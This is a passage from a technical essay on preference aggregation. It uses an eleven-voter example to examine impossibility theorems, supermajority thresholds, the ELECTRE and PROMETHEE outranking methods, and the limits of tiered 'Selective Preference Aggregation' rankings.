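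Ballots that name a favourite and leave the remaining items unranked have this simple structure. The collective ranking puts an item above the others only if more than half the voters name it. In the election, A has five votes, B four and C two, so the procedure ranks nothing. It doesn't even rank A above D, which nobody chose, because only five of the eleven voters stated that preference. The procedure treats everyone equally and gives nobody a veto, but it avoids the theorem by collecting very little information.

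### Giving up unanimity

Unanimity is a weak requirement, and Yasusuke Murakami showed in 1968 that dropping it gains nothing when the ranking must be complete. If a procedure accepts every profile and satisfies IIA, and any item can rank above any other on some profile, it has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a voter whose strict preferences it always reverses.

Allowing gaps adds a possibility. Suppose the procedure is transitive, accepts every profile, satisfies IIA, ranks some pair strictly on some profile, and can place any item above or level with any other. When everyone strictly prefers one item to another, it must then do one of the following, and do it for every such pair:

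- follow the unanimous preference
- reverse it
- leave the pair unranked

To see why the behaviour has to be uniform, suppose that whenever everyone prefers X to Y, the ranking puts X above Y or ties them. The conditions guarantee that the procedure ranks Y above Z for some set of preferences between Y and Z. If voters hold those preferences and all place X above both, transitivity puts X above Z. By IIA, the procedure therefore ranks X above Z whenever everyone prefers X to Z, and the argument extends to the other pairs.

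A procedure can leave unanimous preferences unranked, but such procedures are strange. One example follows one voter on pairs about which a second voter is indifferent, and leaves every other pair unranked. In the election, nobody is indifferent between any two candidates, so this procedure would not even put D last. If a procedure must also compare at least one pair on every profile, only dictators and inverse dictators remain. Dropping unanimity therefore removes the least controversial comparisons without making it easier to rank a pair on which a few people disagree.

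### Other collective judgements

The same pattern appears when groups make judgements that are not rankings. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) describes a group that must answer several related yes-or-no questions, where only some combinations of answers are permissible. This description also covers a strict ranking of four items, which answers six questions, such as whether A is better than B. Only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of answers form a ranking. In the election, the majority's six answers are not among those 24 because they contain a cycle.

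The conditions resemble Arrow's. The collective answer to each question must depend only on individuals' answers to that question, and it must match their answer when they all agree. Whether these conditions force a dictatorship depends on how the questions constrain one another. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) allowed abstentions on some questions and proved that the structural conditions that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy with them. They obtained Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems as special cases.

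The result suggests that a court or committee with closely connected questions cannot escape the problem just by leaving some unanswered. It does not apply if the questions are unrelated and every combination of answers is permissible, since the group can then decide each by majority vote without contradicting itself. Filmus, in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, has since removed the unanimity condition from the model without abstentions and provides a computer-checkable version of his main results.

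### Which condition to drop

A procedure that ranks pairs despite a few objections, without giving anyone a veto, must give up one of the remaining conditions. Restricting the permissible profiles works where preferences have a suitable structure, but the people running an election usually cannot guarantee that structure. The other options are to give up transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

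Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, examine collective rankings that must be consistent but need not be transitive. Consistency, as the economist Kotaro Suzumura defined it in 1976, forbids any loop of comparisons in which at least one is strict. This guarantees that the gaps can later be filled to make a complete, transitive ranking without reversing any verdict.

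One procedure ranks X above Y when all voters, or all but one, prefer X. Its comparisons can't form a loop, such as X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, when there are fewer items than voters. Every voter must disagree with at least one comparison in a loop, since no voter's own ranking contains one. Each comparison overrules at most one voter, so a loop in this election of eleven voters would need at least eleven items, and there are only four. If one voter moves D to the top of their ballot, this procedure still ranks A, B and C above D by ten votes to one, while the strong Pareto rule ranks nothing.

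The restriction on the number of items matters. With at least as many items as voters, Bossert and colleagues prove that no consistent procedure can meet the following conditions:

- It ranks some pair strictly on at least one profile.
- It judges every pair by the same standard, using only preferences about that pair, and an item never loses a verdict by gaining support.
- For every voter, there is a profile on which the procedure overrules one of that voter's strict preferences, either with the opposite verdict or with a tie.

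Political elections usually have far more voters than candidates, so they can use procedures of this kind. In metasearch, by contrast, a handful of search engines rank hundreds of pages.

Even with few items, the collective ranking can fail to be transitive, and someone has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a procedure ranks one item above another only when at least nine of eleven voters prefer it. Seven voters rank three items XYZ, two rank them ZXY and two rank them YZX. Nine voters prefer X to Y and nine prefer Y to Z, but only seven prefer X to Z, so the procedure ranks X above Y and Y above Z without ranking X above Z.

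The procedure could restore transitivity by inferring X above Z, but that would violate IIA. If everyone moved Y to the bottom of their ballot, the voters would still split 7 to 4 between X and Z, but the procedure could no longer make the inference and would leave the pair unranked. Withholding X above Y or Y above Z would also restore transitivity, but it would violate IIA too, because a comparison with nine supporters would then depend on how people rank a third item.

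*Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014) attributes Arrow's result mainly to combining independence with the requirement that one fixed collective preference determine every choice, whatever items are available. A procedure that publishes a ranking has to meet that requirement, so independence is the more promising condition to relax. Giving up transitivity would help little, because anyone who reads that X is above Y and Y is above Z will conclude that X is above Z, whether or not the procedure has counted how many voters agree.

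## Ranking only what a large enough majority supports

The rule that tolerates one objector belongs to a family of supermajority rules. Each ranks X above Y if at least a share *q* of the voters prefers X to Y, and leaves the pair unranked if neither item has that much support. The share must be more than one half, or the rule could rank a pair in both directions. Setting *q* to 100 per cent gives the unanimity rule, and the nine-vote requirement corresponds to 82 per cent. Lowering *q* ranks more pairs, but if *q* is too low, cycles can occur again.

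### How high the threshold must be

Suppose a supermajority rule returned a cycle of four items, with W above X, X above Y, Y above Z and Z above W. A voter with a transitive ranking can agree with at most three of these four comparisons. Average support across the four is therefore at most 75 per cent, so at least one comparison has support of 75 per cent or less. If the required majority *q* is above 75 per cent, the rule would not make that comparison, so the cycle cannot occur.

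The same argument gives a limit of (*k* − 1)/*k* for a cycle of *k* items. This fraction grows with *k*, and a cycle among *m* items can include all of them, so no cycle of any length can arise if

*q* > (*m* − 1)/*m*.

No lower threshold prevents cycles in every electorate. If equal numbers of voters rank four items WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, exactly 75 per cent of voters support each preference in the cycle: W over X, X over Y, Y over Z and Z over W.

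The bound approaches unanimity as the list grows. For 175 items, *q* must exceed 174/175, or about 99.4 per cent. With 1,100 voters, a majority could overrule at most six people on any pair, and with 175 voters or fewer, every voter would have to agree.

For eleven voters, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Votes required | Comparisons in the election | Most items for which a cycle is impossible |
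|---|---|---|
| 6 | A over B, B over C, C over A, and all three over D | 2 |
| 7 | A over B, B over C, and all three over D | 2 |
| 8 | B over C, and all three over D | 3 |
| 9 | B over C, and all three over D | 5 |
| 10 | A, B and C over D | 10 |
| 11 | A, B and C over D | No limit |

A threshold of six votes is ordinary majority voting, and it brings back the cycle. A threshold of seven is too low to rule out cycles among four items in general, but these ballots do not produce one. The bound matters most to a group that must fix its threshold before anyone votes. Once the ballots are in, anyone can check the comparisons for cycles, and a threshold below the bound may produce none.

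The last column comes from a more general quantity, the Nakamura number. A group of voters is winning if it is large enough to settle a comparison, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups with no voter common to all of them. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives it as *n*/(*n* − *v*), rounded up, for *n* voters when a comparison needs *v* votes. Under the nine-vote requirement, each winning group leaves out at most two of the eleven voters, so it takes six groups for every voter to be left out of at least one. The number is infinite only if some voter belongs to every winning group and therefore has a veto.

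Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that this number limits how many items a group can rank while guaranteeing that some item has nothing ranked above it. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) states that the guarantee holds exactly when the number of items is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. With nine votes required, it holds for up to five items.

Suppose there are four items and each has another ranked above it. Then for each item, at least nine of the eleven voters prefer something else, and at most two do not. These exceptions total at most eight voters across the four items, so at least three voters must prefer something else to each of the four, including their own favourite, which is impossible.

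Kumabe and Mihara show that this argument holds even if voters' preferences are circular, as long as each voter has at least one item to which they prefer no other. The guarantee therefore still holds if an annotator judges pairs one at a time and contradicts himself about the weaker answers, although the collective comparisons might then contain a cycle below the top.

Kumabe and Mihara also propose a stricter shortlist, which drops an item if every member of a winning group prefers some other item, even if they disagree about which. This list, too, is never empty when there are fewer items than the Nakamura number, but it can discard a good compromise. Suppose one of five items is the second choice of all eleven voters, and the other four are the favourites of three, three, three and two voters. Nobody could object much to the shared second choice, and no item ranks above it in the collective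 ranking. The stricter list still drops it, because all eleven voters prefer something else, and keeps the three items with three supporters each.

Long lists also cause problems for the rules that Blair and Pollak (1982) studied in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*. These rules accept every profile, respect unanimity, satisfy IIA and avoid cycles, but need not be transitive. When there are more items than voters, some voter must have a veto over at least a critical number of pairwise decisions. As the number of items grows without limit, the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches 100 per cent.

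### What a chain of comparisons guarantees

A set of comparisons can be free of cycles without being transitive. With seven of the eleven votes required, the rule ranks A above B and B above C but does not compare A with C. Inferring from the first two rankings that A belongs above C would put A ahead even though six voters prefer C to A.

How bad this can get depends on the dissent level τ, the largest share of voters that any published comparison may overrule. Here τ is 1 − *q*. Consider a chain of *k* comparisons, such as W above X, X above Y and Y above Z, where *k* is 3. A voter who agrees with every step must also prefer W to Z, because the voter's own ranking is transitive. At most a share τ fails to agree with each step, so at most *k*τ fails to agree somewhere along the chain. The conclusion therefore has the support of at least

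1 − *k*τ

of the voters, and the rule guarantees nothing beyond that.

Under the nine-vote requirement, τ is 2/11. A chain of two steps guarantees seven supporters out of eleven, and a chain of three guarantees only five. These ballots reach that minimum:

- Five voters rank the items WXYZ.
- Two rank them XYZW.
- Two rank them YZWX.
- Two rank them ZWXY.

Of eleven voters, nine prefer W to X, nine prefer X to Y and nine prefer Y to Z. Six of the eleven prefer Z to W, even though the published comparisons look like a well-supported ranking from W down to Z.

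To ensure that every implied comparison has a majority behind it, *k*τ must stay below one half for the longest possible chain, which has *m* − 1 steps. For four items, τ must be below 16.7 per cent, and for 175 items below 0.29 per cent. This is stricter than preventing cycles, which for 175 items allows dissent of up to 0.57 per cent. If τ is 5 per cent, only chains of up to nine steps guarantee a majority.

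These figures assume that each step has different objectors. If the same two people objected to all three steps, nine voters would still support the conclusion. The publisher has the pairwise counts and can look up the support for each implied comparison, which is safer than relying on the bound. If support is too low, the publisher can withhold one of the steps or use a tiered ranking, which leaves no comparison to be inferred.

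The nine-vote requirement needs no such repair in the election. The only comparisons that chain together are B above C and C above D, and all eleven voters rank B above D.

### Policies in several dimensions and the 64 per cent rule

A threshold that rises with the number of items is useless when the options form a continuum, such as every possible combination of a tax rate and a defence budget. With infinitely many items, the threshold becomes unanimity. Joseph Greenberg found in 1979 that a lower threshold can be enough if voters' preferences fit the shape of the continuum.

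We can represent each policy as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each issue. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes Greenberg's result, which assumes that the available policies form a closed, bounded region without dents or holes, and that voters' preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity roughly means that a mixture of two policies is never worse than the worse of the two. Under these assumptions, some policy is certain to be unbeaten if a challenger needs the votes of more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the electorate. The threshold is one half for a single issue (where the median voter's favourite wins), two-thirds for two issues and three-quarters for three. This is the same formula as the cycle bound, with *d* + 1 in place of the number of items.

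With two issues, the worst case is three voters at the corners of a triangle, each preferring policies closer to their own corner. From any point inside the triangle, a small move straight towards one side brings the policy closer to both voters at the ends of that side, so two-thirds of the electorate support a change whatever the current policy.

Greenberg's threshold guarantees an unbeaten policy, but cycles can still occur among other policies. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) note that without some restriction on preferences, cycles are possible under any requirement short of 100 per cent. They show that requiring 64 per cent eliminates all cycles, for any number of issues, if voters are sufficiently alike. They restrict both the form of each voter's preferences and how preferences are distributed across the population.

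In the simplest version, every voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The ideal policies must also be spread over a convex region, for example thinning out steadily from a single centre, and not divided into distant clusters with few people between them. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, later weakened these conditions considerably and proved that the mean voter's ideal policy, which is the average of all voters' ideal policies, cannot lose to any challenger that needs 64 per cent of the vote to win.

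The triangle shows where the number comes from. Suppose the voters are spread evenly over its area instead of placed at the corners, and the current policy is the mean voter's ideal, at the triangle's centre of gravity. A straight line then separates the supporters of any challenger from the centre. Even a line through the centre has at most 5/9 of the area on either side, so no challenger can win more than 56 per cent. With *d* issues and an even spread, a challenger can win at most 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*. This limit rises with the number of issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent.

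The same geometry rules out cycles. If 64 per cent of voters prefer one policy to another, the mean voter must share that preference, since any side of the line that contains the mean has at least 36.8 per cent of the voters. Every comparison the rule makes therefore matches the mean voter's own ranking, which is transitive. Any conclusion drawn from a chain of comparisons also matches that ranking, so at least 36.8 per cent of voters agree with it, however long the chain. Without the assumptions about voters, the general bound for a 64 per cent threshold guarantees the agreement of only 28 per cent after two steps and of none after three.

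It is hard to say how often real populations meet these conditions. Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and company charters rarely require majorities above 70 per cent, although elections can involve dozens of issues, and with that many Greenberg's worst case would require near-unanimity. They suggest that ideology ties the issues together, so candidates compete along only a few dimensions. They cite research on the United States Congress in which two dimensions nearly always accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in members' votes.

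The model starts from Greenberg's worst case, with the few ideological dimensions chosen at random. As the number of issues grows, a simple majority almost surely becomes enough to keep the mean voter's policy unbeaten. Random choice is a generous assumption, though, because parties benefit from campaigning on the issues that divide voters in their favour.

The 64 per cent rule is thus a poor guide when the structure of preferences is unknown. In the election, 64 per cent is just over seven votes, so the rule would require eight and would rank B above C, and A, B and C above D. This produces no cycle, but Caplin and Nalebuff's argument does not guarantee that result for ballots that fall into three distinct groups, as these eleven do. The rule is least dependable when a population is split into camps, which is also when a group has most reason to consider abstaining.

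### ELECTRE and the power of veto

Decision analysts have treated an unranked pair as a normal result since the 1960s, when Bernard Roy developed the ELECTRE family of methods in France. These methods usually help one decision-maker compare options on several criteria, such as cost and quality. The criteria take the place of voters, and each has a weight. Roy thought an analyst should leave two options with very different strengths unranked if the available information does not support a comparison.

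In a simple version of ELECTRE, one option outranks another, meaning that it counts as at least as good, if it passes two tests. The criteria on which it scores at least as well must together have enough weight, and it must not be worse by more than a set amount on any criterion, so a large enough shortfall on one criterion acts as a veto. If only one of two options outranks the other, the method ranks it higher. If each outranks the other, they tie, and if neither does, the pair stays unranked.

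Suppose a town is choosing a site for a library and scores three sites from 0 to 10, where higher is always better:

| Site | Cost (weight 40%) | Access (weight 35%) | Space (weight 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Mill | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Station | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The town requires 60 per cent of the weight and sets the veto at a gap of five points. Harbour beats Mill on cost and space, which together have 65 per cent of the weight, and it is four points worse on access, which is too little for a veto. Mill beats Station on the same two criteria and is only three points worse on access. Harbour beats Station on cost and space, but it is seven points worse on access, so the veto applies. Station has only 35 per cent of the weight against Harbour, so the pair stays unranked.

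The resulting ranking puts Harbour above Mill and Mill above Station, but does not compare Harbour with Station. Anyone who chains the two comparisons will put Harbour above Station. The veto was meant to block that conclusion, because the two losses of access are tolerable separately but not together.

Cycles can also occur. Freixas and Kurz show that the formula for the Nakamura number gives a safe lower limit when voters have unequal weights, and the same reasoning applies to criteria without tied scores. Ruling out cycles among three options therefore requires more than two-thirds of the weight, a threshold that would leave all three sites in this example unranked.

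The veto can protect a minority with a strong objection, which pairwise counts cannot do. It works well for a single decision-maker, who can decide how many points of access are too many to lose. Among many people, it requires a common scale for the strength of their objections, and Arrow doubted that one exists. It also rewards exaggeration, because a single voter can block a comparison by reporting an enormous loss.

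### PROMETHEE with and without gaps

Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE, another outranking method, in 1982. The user first decides, for each criterion, how strongly a difference in scores counts as a preference. In the library example, suppose a gap of three or more points counts fully and a smaller one not at all. PROMETHEE then calculates two figures for each option, both averaged over its rivals: the total weight of the criteria on which it beats a rival, and the total weight of those on which it loses.

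Harbour beats Mill on cost and loses to it on access. Harbour also beats Station on cost and loses to it on access, and its two-point lead over Station on space is too small to count. Between Mill and Station, only Station's lead on access counts.

| Site | Average weight won | Average weight lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Station | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| Mill | 17.5% | 37.5% | −20 |

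PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well on both wins and losses and better on one of them. It ranks Harbour and Station above Mill, but doesn't rank them against each other, because Harbour both wins more and loses more than Station. PROMETHEE II subtracts losses from wins and ranks by the difference, which puts Station first, Harbour second and Mill third. This complete ranking doesn't show that Harbour has larger advantages and larger drawbacks than Station.

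PROMETHEE I is always transitive, because if one option does at least as well as a second on both figures, and the second does at least as well as a third, then the first does at least as well as the third. But it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Mill, the worst site, drops out, Harbour wins 40 per cent of the weight against Station and loses 35, so both versions rank Harbour above Station. With Mill included, PROMETHEE I did not rank the two against each other, and PROMETHEE II put Station first and Harbour second. ELECTRE's result for Harbour and Station would not change, because it depends only on those two sites.

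A gap in PROMETHEE I also does not indicate that people disagree. If the method is applied to the eleven ballots, with each voter as a criterion of equal weight and every preference counting fully, it never abstains unless two items tie. Each voter prefers one item of every pair, so an item's shares of wins and losses always add up to 100 per cent. An item with a larger share of wins than another therefore has a smaller share of losses, and the two figures rank the items the same way. Both versions return Borda's ranking, BACD.

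## Tiered rankings that withhold contested comparisons

When every voter submits a strict ranking, disagreement between voters never causes PROMETHEE I to leave a pair unranked. Selective Preference Aggregation, a method by Kadekodi and colleagues, starts with a limit on how many people a comparison may overrule. It sorts items into tiers so that every comparison between tiers stays within that limit, and it leaves items within a tier unranked. The result is always transitive and easy to compute. But the method also withholds some comparisons that nearly everyone, or even everyone, accepts.

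### The optimisation problem

The user first sets the dissent level τ, which can be zero or any share below one half. For *p* people, the method then looks for the tiered ranking that

- places as many pairs of items as possible in different tiers, and
- never puts X in a higher tier than Y if more than τ*p* people fail to prefer X strictly to Y.

People who are indifferent between X and Y, or who never compared them, count as not preferring X. So for every published comparison, at least a share 1 − τ of all the people strictly prefer the higher-ranked option, and this share is always more than half.

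The limit applies to each comparison separately, so the ranking as a whole can overrule many more people. Suppose four voters submit the ballots XYWZ, XZWY, WYXZ and WZXY. With τ at 25 per cent, the method puts W and X in the top tier and Y and Z below. Three voters support each of the four comparisons, but a different voter opposes each one, so the ranking contradicts all four voters. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that a ranking of *n* items contradicts at most *n*²/4 times τ*p* people. For ten items, this bound includes everyone once τ reaches 4 per cent. A single person may also disagree with every comparison in the ranking.

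### From counts to tiers

Four items can form 75 different tiered rankings, and ten items can form more than 100 million. The algorithm finds the best one without searching through them:

1. For every two items X and Y, count the people who rank X at least as high as Y.
2. Draw an arc from X to Y if this count is greater than τ*p*.
3. Put two items in the same tier if a path of arcs leads from each to the other. Computer scientists call these groups strongly connected components.
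4. Order the tiers so that every arc between two tiers runs downwards.

An arc from X to Y means that Y cannot rank above X, because too many people would object. It does not mean that X ranks above Y, since enough people may object to that order too, in which case arcs run both ways.

In the eleven-voter election, arcs run from A, B and C to D and none run back, since nobody prefers D to anything. Among A, B and C, the arcs depend on τ:

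| Dissent level τ | Arcs among A, B and C |
|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 2/11 | Both ways on every pair |
| From 2/11 to just under 4/11 | All except C to B |
| From 4/11 to just under 5/11 | All except C to B and B to A |
| From 5/11 to just under 1/2 | Only A to B, B to C and C to A |

The arcs from A to B, B to C and C to A remain at every level, and they are enough to connect all three items. So the output is the same at every level, with A, B and C together above D.

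The tiered ranking never places B above C, although nine of the eleven voters prefer B to C, which is enough to meet the limit once τ reaches 2/11. Six voters prefer C to A, so A cannot be above C, and seven prefer A to B, so B cannot be above A. In a tiered ranking, an item that is not above another is level with it or below it. B is therefore no higher than A, and A is no higher than C, so B cannot be above C, however many voters prefer it.

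### Why the result is optimal and unique

The argument about B and C applies to any loop of arcs. Each item in the loop must be at least as high as the next, and the last must be at least as high as the first, so all of them share a tier. Every tiered ranking that respects the limit therefore keeps each connected group in one tier.

The algorithm separates everything else. Its ranking respects the limit because no arc runs from a lower tier to a higher one. Any other permissible ranking must merge some of these tiers, which loses all the comparisons between them.

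It cannot change their order either. For any two items, at least half the people rank the first at least as high as the second, or at least half do the reverse. Since τ is below one half, every pair has at least one arc between its items, and that arc fixes which tier is higher. If τ could equal one half, the solution might not be unique. With only two people, one ranking X above Y and the other Y above X, there would be no arc between X and Y, and the rankings XY and YX would be equally good.

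The method ranks X above Y exactly when no chain of items leads from Y to X in which more than a share τ of the people rank each item at least as high as the next. Such a chain would require Y to stand at least as high as X. Without one, there is no arc from Y to X, so there must be an arc from X to Y, and X belongs to the higher tier.

A publisher can use this condition to explain any gap in the ranking. It can tell the nine voters who prefer B to C that it didn't rank B against C because six of the eleven voters prefer C to A and seven prefer A to B. They may not find this satisfying, since they asked about B and C and the explanation depends on A.

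### All dissent levels at once

Raising τ only removes arcs, so it cannot create a new chain. A comparison that appears at one level therefore remains at every higher level below one half. As τ rises, tiers may split but never merge or change places. Someone who chooses τ after seeing the results can decide how many comparisons the ranking includes, but cannot reverse any of them.

The arcs change only when τ*p* reaches one of the counts, so it is enough to try τ = 0 and τ = *c*/*p* for each count *c* below half the number of people. In the election, these levels are 0, 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11.

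In the introductory example of Kadekodi and colleagues, different levels of τ give different rankings. Five people unanimously prefer each of two items to each of two others, so a τ of zero gives two tiers of two. One person dissents on the upper pair, so it separates at a τ of 1/5. Two people dissent on the lower pair, so it separates at 2/5, which completes the ranking. A committee with money for three grants could look for the lowest τ at which the top tier contains three proposals. If no level produces such a tier, the committee might fund fewer proposals or look for more money.

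With *n* items and *p* people, the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*²*p*, or roughly the number of individual pairwise preferences. Twenty people who rank a thousand items supply about ten million of these. Counting them takes most of the time. After that, each τ takes time proportional to *n*², and the algorithm needs to try at most about *p*/2 values of τ. Finding every ranking it can produce therefore takes time of the same order as finding one. Kemeny's rule has no method with a comparable guarantee.

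### The top tier and the Smith set

Each item in the top tier beats every item below it by a majority. The top tier therefore always contains the Smith set, the smallest group with this property. If nobody is indifferent and no answers are missing, the top tier equals the Smith set at the highest dissent levels. Every outside item loses to every member of the Smith set by a majority, so when τ is close enough to one half, no arc leads into the set from outside. The second tier is then the Smith set of the remaining items, and so on.

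This result still holds when preferences between two items are evenly split. An even split creates arcs in both directions, as it does in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021), which analyzes the Smith set under the name "top cycle." The tiers at the highest levels are the same groups that Condorcet-fuse uses to merge search results, except that Selective Preference Aggregation leaves the items within a group unranked.

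Indifference can make the top tier larger than the Smith set. If five people prefer X to Y, four prefer Y to X and two are indifferent, the Smith set contains only X. But six of the eleven do not strictly prefer X to Y, so X and Y share a tier at every permissible τ.

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules agree with every comparison in a tiered ranking because both meet the extended Condorcet criterion. Borda's rule can disagree. For example, if the two voters who rank the items CABD do not vote, the tiered ranking at τ = 4/9 is ABCD, with one item in each tier, but Borda's rule still puts B first.

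### When one item stands alone

Kadekodi and colleagues state that if a majority prefers one item to all the others, that item stands alone in the top tier once τ is high enough. They describe this as a way to find a Condorcet winner. The wording could mean that one majority ranks the item first, or that the item beats each rival by majority, possibly with different supporters each time. Their proof covers only the first case, but the result also holds in the second.

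The exact condition is that, against each rival, more than half of all the people strictly prefer the item. For each rival, some share of people do not strictly prefer the item, and the item separates at the largest of these shares. From that level upwards, no arc leads into the item, so it forms the top tier alone. Below that level, an arc leads into it from at least one rival. When nobody is indifferent, an item that meets the condition is a Condorcet winner.

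The appendix also claims a converse based on first choices: if no item is the first choice of a majority, the top tier contains at least two items at every τ. The ballots ABC, BAC and CAB, each cast by one voter, are a counterexample. Each item is the first choice of one voter, but A beats both B and C by 2 votes to 1, so at a τ of one third no arc leads into A, and A stands alone in the top tier. The appendix's proof shows that an item with enough first choices stands alone, but the converse requires showing that an item standing alone must have enough first choices.

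If the top tier contains several items at every τ, no item has a strict majority of all the people against each rival, and the group may want to deliberate further. An item does not need a majority of first choices to win.

### How a single result can merge every tier

*Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives an example of four items that are all in the Smith set. W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, so five of the six pairs fit the order WXYZ. But Z beats W. This one result completes the cycle W, X, Y, Z, W, so a tiered ranking of these items has only one tier at every τ.

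The same can happen with any number of items. Suppose the majorities among 175 items match a single order on 15,224 of the 15,225 pairs, but a majority prefers the last item to the first. All 175 items then share one tier, so the tiered ranking withholds every comparison. Kemeny's rule could overrule a narrow majority for the last item and keep the other comparisons. Such a case is possible because, as Brandt and colleagues prove, every pattern of majorities arises from some set of voters.

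How often tiers merge depends on how much people agree. If the Smith set contains every item, there is a single tier at every τ. In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) studied a fixed, odd number of voters who each rank the items at random. As the number of items grows, the probability that the Smith set contains every item approaches 100 per cent. With three voters and *n* items, the probability that it omits at least one item shrinks at the rate 1/√*n*, and with more voters it shrinks faster.

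Berchenko and Liu chose this setting partly because a small panel of annotators may judge a very large number of answers from a language model. Real annotators agree far more than random rankings do, so the theorem does not imply an empty result for them. But it does show that when people mostly disagree about a list, adding items makes a useful tiered ranking less likely, even though each new item adds more pairs to compare.

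### Missing answers and mistaken ones

Because missing answers count as objections, Kadekodi and colleagues can prove that every published comparison will remain, in the same direction, once those answers arrive. A new answer can only lower the counts, because a person who turns out to prefer X no longer counts towards an arc from Y to X. New answers can therefore remove arcs but not add them, so tiers can only split.

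This guarantee holds at every τ, but it requires a lot of data, because more than half of all the people must have directly compared each pair of items in different tiers. A single item that half the people never compared with anything would have arcs to and from every other item, which would put all the items in one tier. In the web searches of Dwork and colleagues, most pages appeared on only one of the seven engines' lists, so the method would publish no comparisons if absence from a list counts as a missing answer.

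Kadekodi and colleagues claimed in an earlier workshop version that the method handles missing data effectively and is suited to aligning AI models. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they describe the collapse into a single tier as an intended warning that new answers could overturn any claim. But they accept that this makes the method impractical for large applications where each person compares only a few items. Most training data for reward models are like this. The researchers suggest adding assumptions about the probability of the missing answers, or collecting answers more efficiently. Adding assumptions would remove the current guarantee, which holds whatever the missing answers are.

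In the election, ballots that name only a favourite would cause the same collapse even if no data were missing, because no item is the favourite of more than half the voters.

The paper's advice on mistaken answers is less reliable. It recommends a τ of at least 5 per cent when 5 per cent of the answers may be wrong, and says the published comparisons will then survive correction. Suppose twenty people compare X and Y, and 19 prefer X. A τ of 5 per cent permits one dissenter, so the method ranks X above Y. If one of the 19 answered by mistake, the corrected count is 18 to 2, and the method withholds the comparison. Raising τ does not solve the problem in general, because it also admits comparisons with weaker support.

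Reversing a comparison is harder than removing one. The published order must have the support of at least a share 1 − τ of the people, and the opposite order would need the same share to replace it. At least (1 − 2τ)*p* people must therefore change their answers on that pair. Among eleven voters, that is seven people when τ is 2/11, but only one when τ is 5/11. A ranking at the highest permissible τ is thus little better protected against reversal than an ordinary majority vote.

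### Adding a divisive item

Adding an item to the list leaves all existing arcs in place, so it can create new chains through that item but cannot break old ones. Kadekodi and colleagues conclude that each existing comparison either stays as it was or disappears. Items that shared a tier still share one. This is better than Borda's rule, under which adding an item can reverse a comparison.

Still, adding an item can remove many comparisons from the ranking. Suppose the eleven voters consider a new item, E, which five of them rank first and six rank last. With τ at 4/11, an arc needs at least five voters. Six voters prefer D to E, and five prefer E to A, so a chain of arcs now leads from D to A. All five items fall into one tier, although every voter still prefers A, B and C to D. When τ is zero, one voter who ranks E first and another who ranks it last are enough to merge all the items into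 one tier.

People who dislike the current ranking could exploit this by nominating an item that others either love or hate. This could not move their favourite above a rival that was ahead of it, but it could remove the comparison that ranked the rival higher.

Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The election shows this even without adding or removing items. Voters split 9 to 2 between B and C, and the method left the pair unranked. If every voter moved A to the top of the ballot and left the other items in the same order, the split would stay the same, but the method would rank B above C at a τ of 2/11.

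### Unanimous preferences that never appear

Unanimity fails too. Suppose one voter ranks three items XYZ and another ranks them ZXY. Both prefer X to Y, but the first prefers Y to Z and the second prefers Z to X. With two voters, one supporter is enough for an arc at every τ below one half. The arcs from X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X therefore form a cycle, and all three items share a tier.

This counterexample is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the algorithm. It contradicts Kadekodi and colleagues' statement that setting τ to zero shows every comparison on which all users agree. Their own example of an independence violation has the same problem. Two people both prefer one item to another, and then a third item is added that one person considers equal to the first and the other considers equal to the second. All three items collapse into one tier, although both people still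 prefer the first item to the second.

The failure can also occur with an odd number of voters. Suppose three voters submit the ballots WXYZ, ZWXY and YZWX. All three prefer W to X, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to W. These majorities form a loop through all four items, so the method publishes nothing at any τ.

Researchers already knew that the Smith set has this weakness. The lecture slides *Tournament Solutions* note that it can be large enough to contain an item that everyone ranks below some other item. *Range results for some social choice correspondences* (2017) gives an example in which majority voting extended along chains of comparisons has the same weakness. Tiered rankings also have it at the highest dissent levels, and it is worse at lower levels, where smaller minorities can complete a chain.

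It can also arise in an ordinary election. If the two CABD voters do not vote, all nine remaining voters prefer B to C. But four prefer C to A and five prefer A to B, so A, B and C share a tier until τ reaches 4/9. A user who sets τ to zero to see what everyone agrees on would miss the unanimous preference for B over C.

Descriptions of the method should therefore say that the ranking compares items only where at least a share 1 − τ of people agree, not that it compares all such items. The abstract in the conference proceedings by Kadekodi and colleagues gets this right, but their abstract for a later presentation says that the ranking reflects all such preferences. The full paper also says that at least a share τ of people disagree about items in the same tier. Both claims fail when τ is 5/11, because B and C then share a tier even though voters prefer B to C by 9–2. Items may share a tier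 because people disagree about other items.

Weymark's theorem implies that a transitive procedure that treats everyone equally and sometimes overrules a dissenter must give up unanimity or independence. Such a procedure can keep unanimity by giving up independence, as Kemeny's rule does. Selective Preference Aggregation loses unanimity because it ranks items in tiers, which can leave two items uncompared only if both have the same relation to every other item.

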